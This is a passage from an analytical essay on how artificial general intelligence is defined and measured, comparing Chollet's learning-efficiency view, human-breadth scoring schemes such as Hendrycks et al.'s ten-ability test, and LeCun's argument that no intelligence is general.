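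By the median, the best of these agents learn a typical game at least as well as a person does in the same playing time. None of them uses language. But scores vary widely between games. EASimulus scores about eight times the human level at Breakout, 3% of it at Seaquest and 0.1% at Private Eye, and it beats the human on only 12 of the 26 games. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, warn that a few easy games such as Breakout and Boxing inflate the mean, so they prefer to average only the middle half of the scores. Their own agent gets 0.96 on this measure, and EASimulus gets 1.00.

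The 26 games are also relatively easy for agents, since they require no advanced exploration or memory. On the full set of 57, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed 390 million frames, about 75 days of play, to beat the human standard in every game.

The "two hours" includes only time spent playing. Agents also train repeatedly on the same experience or practise inside a world model. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that its agent takes 17 hours on one graphics card to learn Breakout, compared with 75 hours for an earlier agent. Chollet mentions computing time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency, but his formula counts only information.

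People can also learn faster than the standard suggests. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes an informal experiment with Frostbite, a game about building an igloo. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, two of the researchers matched or beat the professional's score with at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. EASimulus reaches about 12% of the human level at Frostbite in two hours.

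These fast learners are not multi-task agents. Each trains a new network for every game, and Peng and colleagues say that building a single model that shares knowledge among tasks remains difficult. Agents such as the XLand agent have many skills in one network, but they acquired them with far more practice. Chollet would also question how new their test tasks are. He dismisses tests made of new levels from a generator the developers already know, and XLand's held-out games use the same kinds of objects and goals as its training games. He would rather train an agent on a game such as Dota 2 and then measure how much experience it needs to learn a related game that its developers did not know would be in the test. The experiment in which NitroGen had to learn a game left out of its training comes closer to that test.

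### Solving the easy tasks first

When an agent fails at Private Eye, it may be narrow, or the game may just be hard. The 57-game agent also took especially long to master it. Counting solved tasks can't distinguish between these explanations. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that can, if we know how difficult each task is. It calls an agent fully general if the agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

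Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Its *capability* $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and its *spread* $S$ measures how far its successes depart from a clean cut-off:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \;-\; \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1, which makes different tests easier to compare.

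Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level, and three agents each solve half of the tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | A scattered half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Only those above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

For B, the integral of $h\,\psi(h)$ is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$. All three agents would score 50% on an ordinary test. But A failed simply because the tasks were too hard for it, and we can predict what else it will manage. B fails at some trivial tasks, so it probably has gaps or depends on tricks that work only in some cases.

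Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to humans, rats, macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and many AI systems, including chess programs, image classifiers and game-playing agents. Humans tended to score as the most general. In a test where 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed at easier ones with a different pattern. Both were less general than most of the people. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, but none of the six neural networks did.

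Ten rats that had to tell new smells from as many as 71 earlier ones showed little generality. The number of smells a rat had to remember did not predict well whether it would succeed. In a set of simple abstract environments, Q-learning agents were about as capable as humans and more general. Across all the tests, the more capable individuals were usually no less general than the others.

The average normalised generality of 23 AI systems playing Atari games was above 0.8, which means that they mostly succeeded at the easier games and failed at the harder ones. The researchers judged difficulty from the scores of a human or of the systems themselves. This result doesn't make the systems generally intelligent. The experiments also tested what each subject could already do, not how it learned. The measure could in principle cover learning, but someone would first have to work out how difficult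 each skill is to acquire.

How general an agent without language appears depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. Suppose half the tasks at every difficulty are verbal, and an agent solves all the non-verbal tasks but none of the verbal ones. Its curve is then the same as B's, and its normalised generality is 0. If the verbal tasks were removed from the test, the same agent would be perfectly general.

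### Objections

The most practical objection to Chollet's formula is that nobody can calculate its value. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it depends on shortest programs that no general method can find, and he concedes that fully quantifying a system's built-in knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar knowledge and counting the experience each one needs. The Atari comparison doesn't meet this condition, because a games tester who has played for only two hours has decades of experience with ladders, doors and things that chase people, while DQN starts without the concept of an object.

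An agent called EMPA shows how much such knowledge could matter. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) reports that it learned most of 90 simple video games about as efficiently as people did. Its designers tried to give it the background knowledge that people bring to a new game, which standard deep reinforcement learning agents lack. EMPA is good evidence that learning a game at human speed does not require human language. But we don't know how much of the solution its designers supplied, so we can't use the formula to say how intelligent it is.

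The boundary between knowledge and experience also depends on what we are judging. AdA adapts quickly to new XLand tasks because it trained for a long time on others. This training counts as built-in knowledge if we judge the trained network, but as experience if we judge the algorithm that trained it. The two scores may be very different, because $P$ can never exceed 1 and $E$ has no limit, although more built-in knowledge also tends to reduce $G$. People benefit in the same way, because the formula counts what a baby has at birth but not the immense amount of trial and error that evolution needed to produce it.

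*On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The formula doesn't strictly need this assumption, since it adds up experience until the learner reaches a given level of skill. But the ranking of learners can change with the level chosen, much as it changed with training time in Legg and Veness's test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary, doubts that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence. A slow learner who eventually understands more than anyone else is a problem for the definition, at least if we count only the experience needed to reach a modest level.

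*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns of the risk of measuring aptitude at one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is a fair worry about ARC, and Chollet himself lists limited diversity among its possible weaknesses. The worry has less force against his definition of intelligence, which applies equally to games or cooking.

The choice of tasks is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not treat humans as the standard. Chollet thinks such a standard is necessary, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". Someone who agrees can still ask why a human standard should leave out language, which people use in much of what they value. Chollet's answer is that tests that presuppose a language reward what the test-taker already knows, but this doesn't apply to the task of learning a language.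 Almost every child does this, so it surely belongs among the tasks relevant to humans, and an agent that starts with no language could score highly on it by learning quickly once people began to talk to it.

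## The view that general intelligence means human breadth, including verbal skill

People who take the human range of abilities as the standard for general intelligence judge an AI system by what it can do now, including whether it can read, write and hold a conversation. On this view, fast learning is not enough, just as a toddler may learn faster than any machine but can't yet do what an adult does.

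One argument for a human standard is that the alternatives also depend on someone's choice of standard. Legg and Hutter's formula gives no score until someone chooses a reference machine, and Chollet's gives none until someone decides which tasks matter. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues choose human abilities because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence".

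A human standard also fits what people usually mean by AGI. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any military or industrial operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg co-wrote both *Position* and the universal measure of intelligence. The two are compatible, because someone can measure the intelligence of flies and robots on one scale and still reserve the label "AGI" for human breadth.

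The other half of the case is that language is much more than one item on a list of human skills. Adults use it to understand a contract, explain a diagnosis, learn what happened before they were born and agree on a time to meet. An agent that can't do any of this is missing a large part of what people do with their minds. (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks that human intelligence is itself specialised, rejects human-based definitions of generality altogether.)

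### The value of taking instructions

Language also lets a user give a system almost any task. You can ask a language model to plan a wedding or find the mistake in a spreadsheet without a programmer having to prepare for the request. By contrast, the XLand agent accepts only goals built from a fixed set of conditions, and Dreamer needs a new reward and a new network for every task.

People can also convey tasks by demonstration or reward, as they do with dogs. This works well for stacking blocks but badly for "water the plants on Friday unless it has rained", which takes two seconds to say and might take months to demonstrate. It is hard to see how anyone could set the task of refuting an argument without words.

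However, a system can understand a request without being able to carry it out. A language model without a robot understands "make me a coffee" but can't do it. An agent could also be very capable but very hard to instruct, like a clever wild animal. Taking instructions makes a system more useful and much easier to test, but not necessarily more intelligent. Still, understanding instructions is more than a convenience, because a system that understands almost any request must have some grasp of almost anything people talk about.

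### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by *performance*, which is how well a system does compared with people, and *generality*, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The examples in the table date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
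| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

AlphaZero is superhuman because no person can beat it, and narrow because it only plays chess, shogi and Go. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", so playing even better would not make AlphaZero general. ChatGPT was classed as general in 2023 because it could do so many things, although it did most of them no better than an unskilled person. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it.

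Morris and colleagues argue that a general system must be able to learn new skills, because developers can't prepare it for everything people might want from it. They also want it to know when to ask for help and to understand what people think and want.

They think the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They observe that most definitions of AGI concern non-physical tasks, and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. The second observation is true, but it doesn't justify leaving physical tasks out of a definition, because people could use the same argument against any standard that machines don't yet meet.

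No multi-task game agent appears among their examples. The XLand agent would probably go in the narrow column, because its 700,000 games about coloured objects in one simulated world are still a clearly scoped set of tasks. NitroGen is harder to place, because the more than 1,000 games it learned from are all video games but may have little else in common except the gamepad. AdA meets the requirement to learn new skills, though only inside XLand and only until the setup clears its memory. Because the table has only two columns, it groups all these agents with a spelling checker.

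Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a test of AGI should include and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also have gaps. A much better agent without language could therefore reach the general column if few of the tasks were verbal. But Morris and colleagues list "linguistic intelligence" first among the things to test, and they want tasks that people value in real life. Such tasks surely include many that involve language and few with cubes and pyramids.

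They also hold that a definition of general intelligence should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This principle helps an agent without language, because someone who accepts it can object that the agent can't read a letter, but not that the agent doesn't think in words.

### A scale with more steps

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the two columns with six grades of generality:

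- **G.0:** no ability in any domain
- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones
- **G.2:** a closely related set of tasks with a common structure, such as board games
- **G.3:** several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognitive tasks
- **G.5:** all of them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The XLand agent would fit G.2 well, because its games share a structure and a type of objective. An agent without language could perhaps reach G.3 by combining, say, driving, board games and robot assembly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention linguistic, logical and creative elements at this grade, but only as examples. An agent without language could reach G.4 only if most human cognitive domains did not require language, and it could not reach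 G.5.

They also grade systems on autonomy, effect on the environment, and the complexity of their goals. Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three. It drives through traffic without supervision and balances safety, speed and comfort, while the chatbot acts only when a user prompts it. The chatbot scores higher only on generality. This comparison seems right to me, and it suggests that generality matters less to how impressive an agent is than the arguments about AGI imply.

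### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and analysing statistically which results correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory at least implicitly.

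The definition covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. Each ability breaks down into smaller tests. Auditory processing, for example, gives 4 points for recognising speech, 3 for the quality of the system's voice, and 1 each for hearing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 points an agent without language could earn, so the tally here is this report's own, based on their sub-scores and sample questions. It assumes an agent that is excellent at everything except language, and no such agent exists yet.

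With the tests as given, such an agent could earn about 3 points. Nearly every test begins with a question or instruction in English, so the agent would not know what to do. It could still earn two points on Raven's matrices in picture form and one on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, because the material itself shows the task. In the card sorting test, everyone has to work out the sorting rule from feedback. A strict examiner might not allow even these points, since someone still has to explain the format.

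In the second count, demonstrations, rewards, pictures or mathematical notation replace instructions, and the agent can answer by pointing, drawing or acting. Notation is allowed for the same reason that XLand's goal grids aren't considered human language. A test is excluded only if words are part of the ability it measures.

| Ability | Tests as given | Without words | Main losses without words | GPT-5 |
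|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0 | 2 | Science, history, society and culture | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 0 | 0 | Everything | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 9 | Arithmetic problems told as stories | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | 8 | Matrix puzzles described in words | 7 |
| Working memory | 0 | 7 | Remembering text, altering a spoken sentence | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 8 | Recalling written stories and exact wording | 0 |
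| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 3 | Naming things, finding words, stating facts | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 7 | Writing captions, labelling diagrams | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 2 | Everything except rhythm and music | 6 |
| Speed | 0 | 8 | Reading and writing speed | 3 |
| **Total** | **3** | **54** | | **57** |

Some of these conversions are easy. In one test of long-term memory, a system has to connect faces with names after 48 hours' worth of other experience, and a tester could replace the names with voices. A planning test about stacking blocks works with real blocks. To test whether an agent understands that Mary doesn't know the crisps in the can she is buying are mouldy, the tester could show a film and have the agent pick the more likely ending.

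Six of the other points are harder to justify: 2 for common sense tested with pictures, 2 for following and remembering silent films, and 2 for thinking up ideas and solutions by drawing or acting them out. Without these, the total is 48. If mathematical and logical notation also counts as language, the total drops by another 12 points to 36. The tally already excludes the 4 points that the retrieval test gives for a low rate of false statements, because an agent that never states anything would have a perfect record.

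Language is therefore required for roughly half of the points in the definition, or nearly two thirds on the strictest count, far more than the 10 points explicitly given to reading and writing. This supports the claim that an agent without language lacks too much to count as generally intelligent. But the definition also implies that a system could in principle have about half of human cognitive ability without any language.

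The comparison with GPT-5 needs care because GPT-5 actually scored 57, while 54 is the most an agent without language could score. Present agents of this kind would score far lower. The XLand agent has never seen a face, a clock or an integral sign, and AdA would earn none of the 8 points for long-term memory. GPT-5 earned 29 of its points in general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. It earned none for storing new memories, where an agent that kept learning could do well without language.

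GPT-5's total score depends on the version of the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 58 points in an earlier version, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) repeats that figure. The earlier version's summary table lists 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores add up to 4. The later version lists 4 in both places. GPT-5 was released and scored in 2025, and newer models would presumably do better.

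### How much the weights matter

Hendrycks and colleagues give the abilities equal weight because they don't know which matter most in AI, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory loses only 10 points, even though we might doubt that something unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. The same objection could apply to a system that can't read or talk. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more broadly that the theory comes from psychology, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights, the form of the tests and the method of adding up scores.

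The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, the agent without language would get 0 because it can't read, and GPT-5 would get 0 because it can't store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits multiplication better than addition. They recommend looking at a system's whole profile and not just its total.

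### Definitions that give language a smaller place

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also lists ten abilities, but none is specifically for reading and writing. The ten are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Generation means producing outputs such as text, speech and actions. An agent without language could have each of these abilities to some degree.

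Whether an agent without language would score well depends on the tests. The plan is to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, keep the test questions out of training, and see where each system falls in the range of human results. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. If the test questions are in words, an agent without language will fail them all, even though the list of abilities is neutral.

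OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The definition doesn't mention language or bodies, but both affect what work a system can do. An agent without language might drive, sort parcels or assemble cars, but it could not handle a customer's complaint. A language model might handle the complaint but would need a robot to do the other jobs. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value, and that a system might be capable of valuable work without anyone employing it.

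Hendrycks and colleagues avoid economic definitions of general intelligence because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can make a great deal of money. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Unlike their definition of general intelligence, this term covers physical tasks.

### The claim that language models already qualify

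If the standard is human breadth, language models may have met it already. According to Morris and colleagues, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best models of the time were AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics in many languages, do many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a system must also do tasks well. For example, a model that can attempt any mathematics problem is broad, but it is not good enough yet if it often gets the answer wrong.

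This reply became weaker as the models improved. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are generally intelligent by any standard we would apply to a person. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes the essay's three tiers of evidence. The lowest, which the authors call the Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any humans make. Chen and colleagues think the best models meet the first two.

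They also say that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, lack some abilities, and work quite differently from a brain. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because we can't. They add that slow learning doesn't matter, because a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one, though Chollet would strongly disagree.

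Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on tests shows less than it seems to. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. In another study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did but used different criteria, and they were confident where people were hesitant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and they accuse others of weakening the term.

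Their distinction doesn't depend on their evidence about what models can't do, some of which is quickly becoming outdated. It applies equally to agents without language, which can also do well on new XLand levels without being able to do anything outside XLand. The standard they defend doesn't mention language. Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which gives language about half the points, so people who agree that AGI has not arrived can still disagree about what it would consist of.

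### Whether dropping human-likeness helps agents without language

Chen and colleagues' argument seems at first to support counting agents without language as intelligent too. They say we would recognise the intelligence of an alien that had no body but spoke to us by radio. Now imagine an alien without language that arrives in a spacecraft it designed and built alone, and repairs it with local materials. It would be odd to deny that this alien is intelligent. If lacking a body doesn't disqualify the first alien because bodies are just something humans happen to have, we need a reason why lacking language disqualifies the second.

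According to Chen and colleagues, an agent can be generally intelligent even if it thinks in an alien way, needed thousands of years of practice or can't do everything. They also say that no single test is decisive, so a failure to converse would not automatically rule an agent out.

They drop the requirement that a system be like a human on the inside, but they keep the human range of tasks. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they put literacy and conversation in their lowest tier of evidence. An agent without language would need other evidence of similar breadth, which present agents don't have, though the spacecraft builder might.

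Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about Chen and colleagues' essay, Daniel Story points out a tension in their position. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" when critics mention that humans move around and handle things. If moving well is partly a cognitive task, their definition includes it.

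### Excusing the body but not words

Most of these definitions require a system to do verbal tasks but not physical ones. But the theory behind *A Definition of AGI* includes both kinds of ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including reading and writing as well as touch, smell and bodily movement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, explaining that they wanted to test the mind itself rather than the equipment it uses to move and sense.

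This is a sensible aim, but they don't follow it consistently. A system gets 2 points for a natural-sounding voice, 1 for replying without long pauses or interruptions, and 1 for moving a mouse pointer quickly, though a speech synthesiser is as much an output device as a robot hand. An adult who never learned to read would lose all 10 points for reading and writing, and probably many others, yet most people in history couldn't read and we don't doubt their general intelligence. These people could speak, so they are a counterexample to requiring literacy but not to requiring language.

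The choice has a large effect on the result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that also draws on CHC theory but gives physical skill half the weight, because of the importance of the body in human cognition:

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average cognitive score} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

The cognitive domains are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. An ideal agent without language would get 0 in verbal reasoning and 1 in everything else, so its total would be $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.875$. An ideal language model without a body would get $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. Scores based on the same psychological theory can therefore put either one far ahead of the other.

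Morris and colleagues describe five challenges that Gary Marcus has proposed: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A language model without a robot could attempt all of these except the cooking, which an agent without language could attempt if it didn't have to read a recipe.

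The best defence of treating language and movement differently is that language affects more of what a mind can do. A person who becomes paralysed can still do physics, follow the news and give advice, but someone who lost all use of language would find most of this impossible, even if they could still think. I find this a convincing reason to give language more weight than movement, but not to give movement no weight, since surgeons, carpenters and footballers use their minds to move.

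### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some people think general intelligence requires a body even if we only care about non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues take this possibility seriously. A system may need to act in the physical world to gain the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. If so, a system would need a body to reach AGI, even though having one would not be part of the definition. This would favour agents that learn by acting over models that learn mainly from text.

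Chen and colleagues reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They give the radio alien and a brain kept alive in a vat as further examples. They also argue that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. On this account, a system that reliably predicts what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete has the relevant knowledge of the world, even if it has never held a bottle.

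The Hawking example is weaker than it looks because Hawking grew up with a working body and used it to learn about objects, distances and people. His case shows that someone can lose most movement and remain brilliant, but not that someone could become intelligent without ever having acted in the world. The argument about prediction is better because we can test it. If models trained mostly on text can answer questions about unfamiliar physical situations as well as people can, they evidently didn't need a body to learn how such situations work.

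Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggests that the critics' real concern is whether a system gets feedback from its environment and adapts to it, rather than bodies as such. This is a more plausible requirement for general intelligence, and it doesn't clearly favour either kind of system. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again gets feedback without a body. The XLand agent has a simulated body and gets feedback at every step, but only from a world of ramps and coloured shapes, where it can't learn much about the real world.

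## The view that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People who measure AI against human breadth, by contrast, assume that humans are generally intelligent. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation that we think of ourselves as general because we can handle all the problems we can imagine, but there are many that we can't imagine.

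LeCun had objected to the term before. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) make the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are specialists, that the usual definitions of AGI don't work, and that researchers should care about how quickly a system can learn useful things.

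### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues think it is circular to call human intelligence general, because people define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. They apply this objection both to the range of things an educated adult can do, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and recognising a face, and to the species' ability to take up almost anything from medicine to plumbing. In their view, evolution made us good at what survival required. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the opposite is true for people.

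Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He has adapted to chess as well as any human, but a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says humans are bad at chess because they can't remember enough of the possible continuations.

But this is about performance, which Morris and colleagues separate from generality. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil likewise describes narrow AI as working at human level "or better" at a specific function. Losing to a computer doesn't reduce the range of things Carlsen can do, such as crossing a busy road, comforting a friend and learning a card game. Echolocation, which the paper mentions only briefly, is a better example because most people can't do it at all.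 Even so, some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though not nearly as well as a bat.

### The case against the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define AGI as an AI that can do the mental tasks humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as one that can do the economically valuable tasks humans can do.

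They then apply three criteria. A definition must describe something that could exist, it must not contradict itself, and it must give researchers a way to measure progress. They think that Legg and Hutter's definition describes something impossible, since no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities aren't general. Chollet's fails for the same reason, as he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". And nobody could measure progress towards OpenAI's goal, they say, without testing an ever-growing list of jobs. (That definition appears twice in their table, once credited to Morris and colleagues, who had quoted it in order to criticise it.)

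The objection to Legg and Hutter seems mistaken. Their formula gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere. The weights also shrink so fast that a finite number of simple environments account for nearly all of the score. Although the paper classifies the definition as being about doing, an agent guided only by reward has to learn what each environment rewards.

The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "unlimited". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but its name isn't a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about words, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They add that believing human intelligence is general has led people to settle for imitating humans. This is a good reason to aim for more than human abilities, but it doesn't show that a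 definition based on human abilities contradicts itself.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical part of the argument is the No Free Lunch theorem, a name for several related results. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that David Wolpert published in 1996, which concerns learners that see some labelled examples and predict the labels of others. If there are two possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen examples right on average.

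Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether the cap is red or brown and whether the stem is thick or thin. Each of the four kinds is either edible or poisonous, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible worlds. A learner finds out about three kinds and has to predict the fourth. If the first three are all edible, two worlds are still possible, because the fourth could be edible or poisonous. A sensible learner predicts "edible" and a perverse one predicts "poisonous", and each is right in one of the two worlds. Two worlds remain whatever the first three turn out to be, so every learner is right in 8 of the 16.

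In general, if $f$ stands for any of the $2^n$ ways of labelling $n$ items, then for any learner $A$ and any item $x$ that it has not seen,

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{f} \Pr[A \text{ predicts } f(x)] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The number of possible worlds grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of mushroom and $2^{1024}$ possible worlds, a number with 309 digits. Goldfeder and colleagues are referring to numbers this large when they say that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

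They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They see the same pattern in species that adapt to a niche and in companies that survive competition. They say the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting those shapes because its designers built it for that one job.

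### Why real problems are different

Wolpert's average gives every possible world the same weight, and almost none of those worlds contain any pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. For a random string $x$ of $n$ bits,

$$P\big(K(x) \le n-k\big) \le 2^{1-k}$$

so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. They also prove that, when the labels are random and there are enough of them, almost certainly no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. Failing at such problems is no mark against human generality, because nothing else could learn them either.

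The theorem applies equally to specialists, whose average over all possible worlds is also 50%. Specialists and generalists alike do better only if their assumptions fit the problems they meet. Which design is better therefore depends on how much real problems have in common, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

Goldblum and colleagues think real-world problems have a lot in common. To test this, they took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small network of a type designed for photographs. It predicted well even though the position of a pixel meant nothing. They also found that GPT-3, an early language model, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the sequences became more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce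 simple sequences. They conclude that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, that real data mostly contain simple patterns, and that one kind of learner can therefore handle many unrelated subjects.

This convincingly answers the use of the theorem against general learners. But it is weaker evidence about a single trained network that has to do everything, because Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network on each table, and classifying rows of data is much simpler than acting in a world. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with learning another when the two share structure, but warn that other tasks compete for the network's capacity.

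Another calculation by Goldblum and colleagues makes the choice between specialists and generalists look less important. Suppose a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples kept out of training. With more than 99% probability, the error rate it measures for the chosen model will be within 3.4 percentage points of the true rate. So if good specialists exist, a program can reliably pick the right one for each job, and the collection would look to a user like one general system. Goldfeder and colleagues say that large models which send each query to a different part of the network already work somewhat like this. They count it as a success for specialisation, but it could equally be seen as a way to build a generalist.

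### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X within days of the podcast that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the passages The Decoder quotes, he concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he thinks brains are "extremely general" because they are approximately Turing machines, and that a system with such an architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He says the same of AI foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses.

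Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if real brains are approximately Turing machines, their limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

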